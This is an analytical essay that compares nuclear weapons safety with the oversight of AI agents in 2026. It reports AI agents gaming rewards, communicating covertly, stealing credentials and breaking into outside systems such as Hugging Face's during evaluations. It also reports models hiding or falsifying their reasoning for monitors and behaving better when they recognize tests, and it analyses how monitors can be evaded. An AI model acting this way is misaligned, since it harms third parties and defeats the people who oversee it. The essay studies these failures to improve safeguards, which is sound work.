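A company cannot simply calculate the right rate, because it does not know how much concealed cheating its monitor misses. The timing of the reward for reports also matters. Hochberg simulated a single network learning many tasks. When the reward and the penalty began together, reports had not replaced concealment by the end of training in about half of the runs with one training method and in all of the runs with another. Rewarding reports from the start avoided this in nearly every run.

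OpenAI is adopting part of this approach. Its new graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitor flags something in training, to avoid teaching models to evade the monitor. However, if the new graders reduce a model's reward when they detect misbehavior, that penalty can teach the model to hide it.

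A company can check whether an agent has stopped cheating or learned to hide it by using a second monitor that plays no part in training. Suppose an agent conceals cheating in 10 percent of its runs, and the training monitor catches 20 percent of these while the independent one catches 70 percent. The first will flag 2 percent of all runs and the second 7 percent. This gap is a warning of hidden cheating, provided staff have checked both monitors' error rates. Agreement between the monitors is weaker evidence that cheating has stopped, because the agent may have learned to evade both. An employer can similarly ask staff in an anonymous survey how many errors they saw last month and compare the answers with the official reports.

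### Just culture

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason used the idea of a just culture to answer the common objection that people will become careless if nobody is to blame, and that victims are entitled to see someone held responsible. An organization with a just culture does not punish honest errors, but it does punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Employees have to know in advance what will be punished. Reason suggests asking whether a colleague with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person will not make the next one behave differently.

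Powell knew he was using the wrong tool, so this was not purely an error. But the torque-wrench rule was new, he was already suited up underground, and another airman might well have made the same choice. A just response would have been to correct him, then ask why the rule was so easy to break and why a dropped socket could reach the tank. Sharing test answers at Malmstrom was dishonest, and a just culture would not excuse it. But with half of the crews involved, applying Reason's question also means examining the commanders who made promotion depend on perfection.

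At an AI company, an engineer who misreads an ambiguous alert should be able to report it honestly without fearing for her job. An engineer who disables a monitor to finish a run on time, knowing the rule and the danger, should expect discipline. Anyone who alters a record afterward should expect it too, because protecting honest reports does little good if concealment is equally safe. The same standard has to apply to managers. A manager who knowingly lets an evaluation run without a working way to stop it has also taken a risk, even though someone else will be on call when it goes wrong.

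Error and recklessness can be hard to tell apart, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that it matters a great deal who decides which one occurred. Senior managers have an interest in blaming their subordinates rather than themselves, and people tend to judge a decision more harshly after a disaster. A company could reduce both problems by giving these cases to a panel that includes the employee's peers and someone from outside the management chain. The panel could first judge the decision from the facts available at the time, without being told the outcome.

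None of this applies to the agent itself. A company can retrain a model or withdraw it, and sometimes should, but that does not hold anyone responsible. People decided what the agent's training rewarded, whether its task was possible, what it could reach and who was watching. Investigators can record in the incident report, by role, who made each decision and what they knew, and then put Reason's question to each of them.

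## What counts as a hazard

Before investigators can ask who made a risky decision, someone has to decide that the event needs investigating, and that requires a definition of danger. Kroll and colleagues follow safety engineers in separating a loss, which is the harm itself, from a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to one. A fire aboard a plane carrying a nuclear bomb is a hazard, and a nuclear explosion would be the loss. US weapons engineers defined that loss precisely enough to set numerical limits on its probability. AI companies have no such limits for their agents, though the nuclear limits covered less than they seem to.

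### Limits on an accidental explosion

The Pentagon's 1968 limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation are 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions and 1 in a million for each accident. They apply only until the warhead receives the signal to prepare for detonation. Each type of weapon has a document listing the temperatures, shocks and other stresses it could face between storage and its target, so designers know which conditions count as normal.

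Another limit is that the conventional explosive around the nuclear core has to squeeze the core evenly to produce a nuclear explosion. That takes a precisely timed detonation, but a bullet or a fall would probably set off the explosive at a single point. Engineers call a warhead "one-point safe" if a detonation at any single point has at most a 1 in a million chance of releasing nuclear energy equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT.

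This rule mattered less for many early bombs, because crews kept the core separate and inserted it in flight. Until they inserted it, no accident could cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the military began replacing these bombs with sealed ones. Because the sealed bombs always contained their cores, they were quicker to use, but their safety had to come from their design.

The designers couldn't burn a million bombs to check the numbers, so they measured how simple parts behaved, such as the temperature at which a weak link fails, and combined the results, as aircraft engineers do. Having a stated limit also helped them find their own mistakes, because they knew exactly what to recalculate when three-dimensional calculations became possible.

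### What the limits left out

If a crew launches a missile because of a false warning, the warhead receives a valid signal and works as designed, so the launch does not violate the 1968 limits. Other Pentagon rules, which contain no probabilities, require "positive measures" against unauthorized or inadvertent launch. The military uses codes and pairs of officers for this purpose.

The armed forces also grade nuclear accidents and incidents with code words:

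| Code word | Roughly what it covers |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | A possible detonation, an unauthorized launch or a similar event that could start a nuclear war |
| Broken Arrow | An accident that does not threaten to start a war, such as a fire or radioactive contamination |
| Empty Quiver | The theft, seizure or loss of a weapon |
| Bent Spear | A significant incident short of an accident |
| Dull Sword | A lesser safety problem |

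The grades depend mostly on what happened to a weapon. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. The warheads were undamaged, so the Air Force reported a Bent Spear.

False warnings are harder to grade because they need not involve a weapon. The Pentagon's list of 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980 includes neither NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 nor those of June 1980. The modern definition of Nucflash covers threatening interference with a warning system, so the military now has a category for such an event. Nuclear forces had numbers for the bomb itself, but this kind of event still has no assigned probability. Whether a false warning leads to war depends on what the people who might decide to use the bomb believe and how frightened they are.

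### Capability thresholds and words for risk

AI companies mostly define danger by what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's capability "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

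Setting a threshold like this is more like classifying a material as explosive than estimating the chance of an explosion. It gives staff a reason to add safeguards but doesn't measure how likely those safeguards are to fail. Words such as "many" and "well-defended" also require judgment, and in August OpenAI determined only that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level.

A capable model is much less dangerous if it does what its developers intend, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment separately from capability. It distinguishes misalignment that would affect nearly everything a model does from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and known problems from unknown ones. Anthropic states most of its conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "low".

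A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. The Pentagon's limit before 1968 was vague in the same way. A low risk from one model over a few months could add up to a substantial risk across several companies and many models.

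Likelihoods expressed in words are also hard to combine. Anthropic concludes that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely", based on four claims that each go no further than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of moderate evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. One of Anthropic's claims rests on experience with its earlier models and another on its alignment assessment of the new ones. Both could be misleading if models have learned to behave well in tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

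### Incidents without a category

Companies are still working out how to estimate what an agent might do, and even how to grade what it has already done, which is easier. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plots AI incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was. An attempt that did no damage can therefore rank high, while the flight of the six missing warheads, which was a mistake, would not. The drawback is that someone has to judge what the agent knew, usually from its written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

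OpenAI grades the incidents it publishes by severity. It gave a rating of "critical" to an incident in which an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. Its Preparedness Framework also uses "critical" for a model that could create new ways of causing thousands of deaths, so a reader who sees only the label could badly misjudge either one.

The agents' behavior before the Hugging Face attack did not fit the categories that OpenAI's staff already had. A security team normally looks for intruders or unauthorized access, but OpenAI had given its agents the shared login they used to leave one another notes. A safety team might look for harm to a user, but no customer was involved. A researcher running the training could see a note asking for a missing file as a harmless quirk.

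OpenAI concluded that recognizing such behavior can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. It also plans to sort misalignment that appears during training by how soon staff must respond. Staff would contain the most serious cases at once, correct others while training continues, and fix the rest before the next run. This is a sensible way to grade events when nobody can yet say how much harm they might lead to. One advantage over the nuclear code words is that staff can act on a warning sign before anything has broken.

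### Agents that look for a way around

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is that an AI agent may search for the weakest part of its safeguards and may behave better during a safety test. This matters because nearly everything engineers know about failure rates comes from things that do neither, such as fires and warheads.

Less than three days after OpenAI's rebuilt software service came online in July, agents were leaving messages there by a different method. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first message board existed, which may have taught them to look for another. Replacing one faulty part of a bomb doesn't make an accident more likely to strike the remaining parts, but OpenAI's repair gave agents still trying to communicate a reason to look harder at whatever its staff had not repaired.

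Nuclear forces also had to guard against people, who have goals of their own. The officers at Malmstrom who rigged their missiles in 1962 understood the safeguards and found a way around them. To guard against such officers, the military used codes, divided authority between two people, and screened and watched its crews. It never set a limit of 1 in a million on the chance that an officer would do this. An AI agent resembles a launch officer or an intruder more than a warhead, so AI companies can learn more from how the military controlled people than from the numerical limits it set for bombs.

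The comparison between AI agents and officers also has limits. A company can inspect an agent's written reasoning and run the same agent thousands of times, which no commander could do with an officer. But copies of one model may all make the same choice, since they lack the differences in background and loyalty that two officers have.

### What past tests can predict

Leveson argues that engineers can assign a probability to a failure only if it occurs at random. Metal parts crack and computer chips burn out in ways that resemble chance, so past failures help predict future ones. Software does not wear out. It usually causes trouble in a situation its designers did not plan for, and it will do the same thing each time that situation arises.

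Language models complicate this argument a little. They choose their words partly at random, so staff can repeat one test many times and measure how often a model misbehaves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (about 21 percent), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate for this test could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 percent.

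Anthropic's search of its own records for unauthorized access to outside systems gives very different rates depending on which transcripts are counted. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That scan found three incidents, or about 1 for every 47,000 transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but the rate is 1 in 2.3 million among the 9.2 million transcripts that showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

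These figures involve different models and somewhat different definitions of an incident. Each also depends on what the agents were asked to do, what they could access and which runs were counted. None of them is *the* failure rate of Claude, so a company could report the smallest one without saying anything false.

If a test produces no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate is very probably below 3/*n*, so about three million runs without a failure would support a claim that the rate is below 1 in a million. Weapons engineers could never have done that many tests, but an AI company can. The main obstacle for the company is that the result applies only to runs like those it has already done, with a model that behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

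Suppose staff think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a serious hidden misalignment. Their test passes 95 percent of sound models and 20 percent of misaligned ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.875). But if a misaligned model usually recognizes the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the chance after a pass is still about 9.5 percent (0.09 ÷ 0.945), so the company has learned almost nothing. Repeating the test would not help much if the model recognizes it each time.

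There is already evidence for this concern. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often on one of peralice's tasks when the instructions mentioned a benchmark. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and warned that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. METR also found some minor misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. A company has no evidence from public use when it first gives a new model access to its own systems.

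### METR's review of Anthropic

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

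The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

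Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is like arguing that an early nuclear bomb was safe because it could not explode without its core, which the crew kept separate. The argument is strong while the capability is missing, and it does not require anyone to know what a more capable model would do. But AI companies are working hard to supply that capability, as the military was when it ordered bombs with the cores sealed inside. Once they succeed, METR's conclusion will have to rest on safeguards and alignment training, which were not its main basis.

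The argument also requires a company to notice when a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, considered whether models could speed up AI research dangerously. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. One reason for the uncertainty, according to the security blogger's commentary, is that models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability, so those tests could no longer measure further gains.

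Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the whole industry has this problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This might show which claims have evidence behind them, though it would not produce a probability to compare with the Pentagon's.

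### Reliability and safety

Leveson distinguishes reliability, where a part does what its designers specified, from safety, where the whole system avoids losses, though people often treat a system as safe if all its parts work. In one of her examples, Navy pilots were moving missiles, and one had orders to test his equipment by aiming at the plane ahead and firing a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one had a poor line of fire. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed his orders and the software had worked as designed.

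Kroll and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. They treat a model's scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment as properties of one component. A company needs good scores, but they don't show that the model will be safe when combined with particular tools, employees and deadlines.

Leveson's method, STPA, begins with the losses that an organization won't accept. Analysts identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, then look at each command that people or machines can give and ask when it would create a hazard. Leveson calls such commands unsafe control actions. Finally, they work out how each one could occur, even if every part works.

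The US Missile Defense Agency used the method in 2005 to look for ways its interceptors might launch by accident. Leveson illustrates the analysis with a fictional system whose operators regularly run tests with simulated interceptors. The launch station reports whether it is connected to simulators or to live missiles. If that report is briefly delayed, a command meant for a test could reach a live launcher. NORAD's 1979 false alarm also began with test data in a live system.

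Anthropic's hacking evaluations had a similar flaw, because Claude was supposed to be in a simulation but could reach the real internet. In Leveson's terms, the loss would be damage to the systems of someone outside the test. The hazard is that an agent with instructions to attack can reach such systems. STPA looks for unsafe control actions of four kinds, which here might include the following:

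| How control can go wrong | Example in a hacking evaluation |
|---|---|
| Someone acts when they should not | Staff start the agents while the test network is connected to the internet |
| Someone does not act when they should | Nobody stops a run after an agent reaches a real company's system |
| Someone acts at the wrong time | Staff check the network only after the agents have started |
| Someone stops an action too soon | Staff turn off monitoring while some agents are still running |

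When competent staff do any of these things, Leveson's usual explanation is that whoever is in control has a mistaken picture of the system. Anthropic's staff could have stopped the run, but they believed the evaluation partner's network was closed, when a misconfiguration had left it open. They had also told Claude that it was closed, so Claude had a reason to mistake a real company's website for part of the exercise.

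This suggests two simple safeguards. Before each run, a program could try to reach an outside address and block the agents from starting if it connects. Staff could also tell agents to stop and report if they see signs that a target is real. Neither requires estimating how likely a model is to be misaligned.

It also avoids having to choose between blaming the misconfiguration and blaming the agent's goals, a choice that Anthropic handled badly. In a letter to Congress, the company attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), summarizes the complaints of a critic who says the company later backed away from that claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better. The harm required both an open network and an agent willing to attack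 through it, so fixing either could have prevented it. But whether the agent's goals were misaligned still matters for later tests, because closing this network wouldn't stop an agent that would also attack from the next one.

STPA depends on analysts imagining how things could go wrong, and an AI agent may go wrong in a way that none of them imagined. Leveson, who developed STPA, wrote in 2019 that AI should not be used in nuclear command and control because nobody could assure its behavior. STPA is therefore more useful for designing an agent's surroundings than for showing that the agent is safe.

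### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put less weight on the difference between agents and other machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people could control. "Normal" here means ordinary and is unrelated to Perrow's normal accidents.

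They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its probability is above zero. They would rather make society resilient, with measures that limit damage whatever its cause, than plan around a probability estimate nobody can defend. For AI systems themselves, they recommend familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on access. Kroll and colleagues similarly reject the idea that risk comes "from AI" itself, and look for it in how models, people and incentives interact.

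The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view. OpenAI's staff gave agents tasks that turned out to be impossible, connected agents that were supposed to be isolated, and restarted the evaluations before anyone had explained what happened. The company could have avoided all three without a theory of its models' goals. Computer security specialists also have long experience with opponents who adapt, and they often design systems assuming that an attacker is already inside.

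Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to withhold important responsibilities from an AI system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. People usually come to trust machines this way, and it would catch a model that is clumsy or takes instructions too literally, but not necessarily one that behaves well because it expects to be watched. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can address before and after release, as do most researchers who work on monitoring agents.

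Their essay appeared more than a year before the attack, but the measures they recommend would be worthwhile even if their view of misalignment is wrong. The disagreement matters more when a model has passed its tests and a company has to decide how much access to give it. If AI is a normal technology in their sense, a long record of good behavior in similar work is a reason to give the model more access. But if the model may have recognized the tests, the company needs protection that does not depend on the model's good behavior, such as a network that staff have confirmed is closed.

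## The speed of change and deployment

Speed affects safety in two ways. People have less time to react when an accident unfolds quickly, and less time to learn about a technology when it changes quickly. Nuclear forces had very little time to react, but they had decades to learn. AI companies replace their models so quickly that few models build up a long record of good behavior.

### Short warnings and long service lives

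A Soviet missile would have taken about thirty minutes to reach the United States, or much less if a submarine fired it from near the coast, but American weapons changed slowly. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, and the Air Force still flies B-52s built in the early 1960s. The Minuteman III missile has been on alert since 1970, and even the accident-prone Titan II stayed in service for 24 years. A mechanic could spend a career on one type of aircraft, and an engineer who fixed a fault in a missile could expect the repair to matter for years.

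The accident record suggests that experience helped. Of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list, 31 happened by the end of 1968, and the only later one was the explosion at Damascus. SAC also stopped flying armed bombers on alert in 1968, and newer weapons were safer, so experience doesn't explain the whole decline. But accidents were most common when the forces were changing fastest. The Air Force kept the Atlas F missile for less than three years, and explosions during fueling exercises destroyed four of its 72 silos in 1963 and 1964.

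New equipment could also cause problems for an experienced organization. NORAD switched to new computers in September 1979, and both sets of false alarms came within the next nine months.

Keeping weapons in service for a long time also keeps bad designs in use, as happened with the old bombs that waited years for a refit. An AI company can withdraw a faulty model much sooner.

### A new model every eight weeks

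OpenAI released six new leading models between February and mid-November 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, dates the first four to February 5, March 5, April 23 and July 9. GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the sixth, GPT-6.2 Astra, second on its intelligence index. The average gap between releases was about eight weeks, and the shortest was four.

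Epoch AI also combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer, and the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. If the trend had continued, the best score in mid-November 2026 would have been 168. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, it was 174, at the top edge of the range Epoch AI considered likely.

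A high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model can do useful or dangerous work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Models are nevertheless doing much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's new code, according to a headline in Linford (2026), *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This may affect what staff know as well as how fast they work. A bomber mechanic learned about the aircraft by taking it apart, but an engineer who mostly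 reviews code written by a model may understand the system less well when it fails.

### What one model shows about the next

In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. By June the company's Fable 5 scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Yet the two models are only about 12 points apart on Epoch's index, less than a year's progress at the usual rate. An average of many abilities can rise steadily while one of them goes from very poor to very good. If that ability is finding flaws in software, a new model may be able to break out of a closed network that contained the previous one.

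Behavior can also change while a company trains a single model. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Staff who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

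Trial and error works best when the next trial uses the same equipment. If a flaw causes an incident once a year on average, it will almost certainly cause one in a missile that stays on alert for 24 years. The chance is only about 14 percent (1 − e^(−8/52)) for a model used for eight weeks, and the next model may have different flaws.

AI companies can partly make up for this by running their models very often. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents, and a flaw that showed up once in every million of those runs would have appeared about 480 times. But the companies lack time for people to find the flaw, explain it and change something in response. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between the Medicare breach in June and its email to the Australian agency in September.

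Evidence that a model is unsafe applies to its successors more reliably than evidence that it is safe. If one model finds a way around a safeguard, a more capable one probably can too, but one model's failure to find a way is little evidence that the next will fail. OpenAI reports that all current frontier models sometimes cheat to earn rewards, so a company should expect its next model to cheat too, even if the method is new.

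Barkett and colleagues argue that companies should treat earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and collect new safety evidence for each generation of models. Older industries developed their safety standards over decades, often after accidents, while none of the frontier AI companies is much more than a decade old. Long experience does not guarantee safety either. Boeing had been making the 737 for about fifty years when it added the flawed software that caused two crashes.

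Barkett and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, with criteria set in advance for going back to an earlier stage. Access should widen only with positive evidence that this is safe, and someone independent of the release team should be able to stop it. If access widens unless someone proves it is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on those who object, as it did before the Challenger launch.

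OpenAI's handling of Astra had some of these features. In August the company slowed the release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The phased release began on September 3, less than four weeks after OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. That may have been enough time to add safeguards, but it left little time to find out how they would fail.

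### Exposure before release

Every accident on the Pentagon's list happened while crews were flying weapons, moving them, or looking after them on a base, rather than trying to use them against an enemy. AI models can also do harm before release, because a company's own staff are already using them. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and only a few of its employees used it.

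A safety review held just before public release would come too late for a model that staff already use heavily, and might never happen if the company doesn't release the model. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, running agents and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it.

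In November the question became whether companies should release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates, and some said internal tests had shown the models to be difficult or even impossible to contain. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

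OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and nobody has counted how many employees hold each view. Keeping models internal helps a great deal if the main danger is that criminals will misuse them. But if the main danger is that a model will act against its developer, keeping it internal leaves it close to the company's code and computers, often with weaker safeguards than a public product has.

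Keeping a model internal also means that fewer outsiders can discover its faults. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 was based partly on the model's public use. A company could replace some of this evidence by giving outside evaluators early access to its internal models.

### The pace of agents and responders

After a serious alert, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and pause work within another 30. If both steps take the full time, the agents can continue for an hour.

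That would be much faster than the five and a half hours responders took on July 19. It would also have been fast enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of the company's systems to having administrator access across several.

Some steps in the attack were much faster. On July 11, 29 minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, some of the company's credentials were on the agents' message board, where any agent that read them could use them. A response that met both of OpenAI's targets would have been too late to prevent the credential theft, but it might have stopped what followed.

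Running many agents also makes delay more serious. In an hour, a thousand agents can do a thousand hours of work and share what they find. People cannot keep up by reading alerts faster. Strategic Air Command dealt with its short deadlines by deciding in advance on a step that one officer could order and later reverse. An AI company could likewise have software automatically suspend an agent that crosses a clear boundary, such as reaching an outside system during a closed test. Staff could then take as long as they needed to decide whether to let it resume.

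Both targets also depend on a monitor detecting a problem. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people watching them. A monitor that relies on this reasoning may therefore detect the problem late or not at all.

### What software makes easier

A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop it, go back to an earlier version, or change its instructions for every user at once. If a new safeguard works, the company can add it to every copy within hours, whereas the military had to refit its bombs one at a time.

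Fast deployment also means a mistake can reach every copy of a system at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A company can reduce this risk by trying a change on a few copies first, although the delay is harder to justify when a dangerous flaw is already causing damage.

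Another advantage for AI companies is that they can study a recorded incident without repeating it. When NORAD reproduced its computer fault in June 1980, it set off a second alert because it was using the live warning system. OpenAI, by contrast, searched millions of past training and evaluation runs for behavior like that of the July agents, and tested its safeguards on records of the attack.

Such a test shows which actions a monitor would have flagged, but not what the agents would have done if someone had interrupted them. To learn that, researchers have to rerun the model in a secure copy of the original environment, and do so many times because its choices vary between runs. They can learn much more this way than from a single crash, provided the company has kept the model and the records.

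Stopping a model completely can take longer than expected. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation on July 20. In the first hours of that day, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models that led the attack, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

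### When a company cannot take a model back

Most of these advantages disappear once other people have the model's weights, because they can train the model further and ignore any correction the developer publishes. The developer also cannot monitor what their copies do and, if someone stole the weights, may not know who has them.

A developer also cannot count on being the only one with a dangerous ability for long. OpenAI introduced its first two reasoning models in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which scores higher than both on Epoch AI's index. By then, withdrawing OpenAI's models would not have made the ability unavailable.

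Some damage is irreversible even if the weights never leave the company. Shutting down an agent does not undo the disclosure of private data it has already published. Agents can also leave things behind for others to use. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attacks in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

A model's flaws can also outlast it, because a company that uses the model's output to train the next one may pass on unwanted behavior. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped work on models derived from the one that had led it, and planned to filter model-generated training data more carefully. A company that wants to undo a bad training decision therefore needs a record of which models came from which.

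Dependence on a system can also make it harder to shut down, as it did with NORAD's warning system. If a model writes most of a company's code and helps run its security, turning the model off may stop much of the work needed to find out what went wrong. The company can stay able to shut the model down by maintaining an older model that can take over essential work, and by making sure enough staff can still do that work themselves.

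## Commercial competition and outside oversight

A company that shuts a model down or holds one back also loses business if its rivals carry on. SAC did not face this risk because Congress funded it and it had no customers or shareholders. Its crews were under military discipline and could not leave for a better offer.

SAC did have competitors, though, including the US Navy and Army as well as the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s the Navy was building Polaris submarines, whose missiles were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on a runway. The Air Force tried to bring the submarines under SAC's command, and the Navy resisted. In 1960 the defense secretary settled the dispute by creating a joint staff to choose targets for both forces. Air Force intelligence officers also predicted far more Soviet long-range missiles than Army and Navy intelligence officers did. Early in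 1960 SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, publicly cited the missile threat as he pressed for money to keep more bombers in the air. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles. The Air Force officers may well have believed their estimates, but the estimates also helped their service's budget.

An organization can therefore be under pressure to take risks without trying to make a profit. But a military service that lost a budget dispute still had its planes, crews and most of its money the next year. An AI company that falls behind may lose customers, and with them the investors who pay for its computers and the researchers who own its shares. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked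 prospectus, Anthropic described a path to more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Companies also face pressures toward safety that SAC did not. People harmed by an AI company can sue it, whereas a 1950 Supreme Court decision bars members of the armed forces from suing the government over injuries they suffer in service. AI companies can also lose customers, since a business is unlikely to keep paying for an agent that breaks into other companies. The threat of losing customers works best against harm that they can see and trace to one product. They know little about how an AI company uses its models internally, and most victims of a catastrophe would never have been its customers.

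### How a rival changes a promise

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause. Each company that carries on adds 2 to both companies' expected losses from an accident, because the public and the government would blame the whole industry. Pausing costs a company 1 if both do it, but 3 if it pauses alone and customers leave. In total, each company loses 4 if both carry on and 1 if both pause. If only one pauses, it loses 5 and its rival loses 2.

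Neither company wants to pause first. But if either were sure the other would pause, it would prefer to pause too and lose 1 instead of 2. Good evidence that the rival would pause would therefore be enough to get both to do so.

Now suppose a company that carries on alone also wins customers worth 3. It comes out ahead by 1, so carrying on is the better choice whether or not its rival pauses. Evidence about the rival no longer helps, and a promise to pause will hold only if breaking it carries a heavy penalty. With these numbers, an outside penalty of more than 2 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice again.

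### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026.

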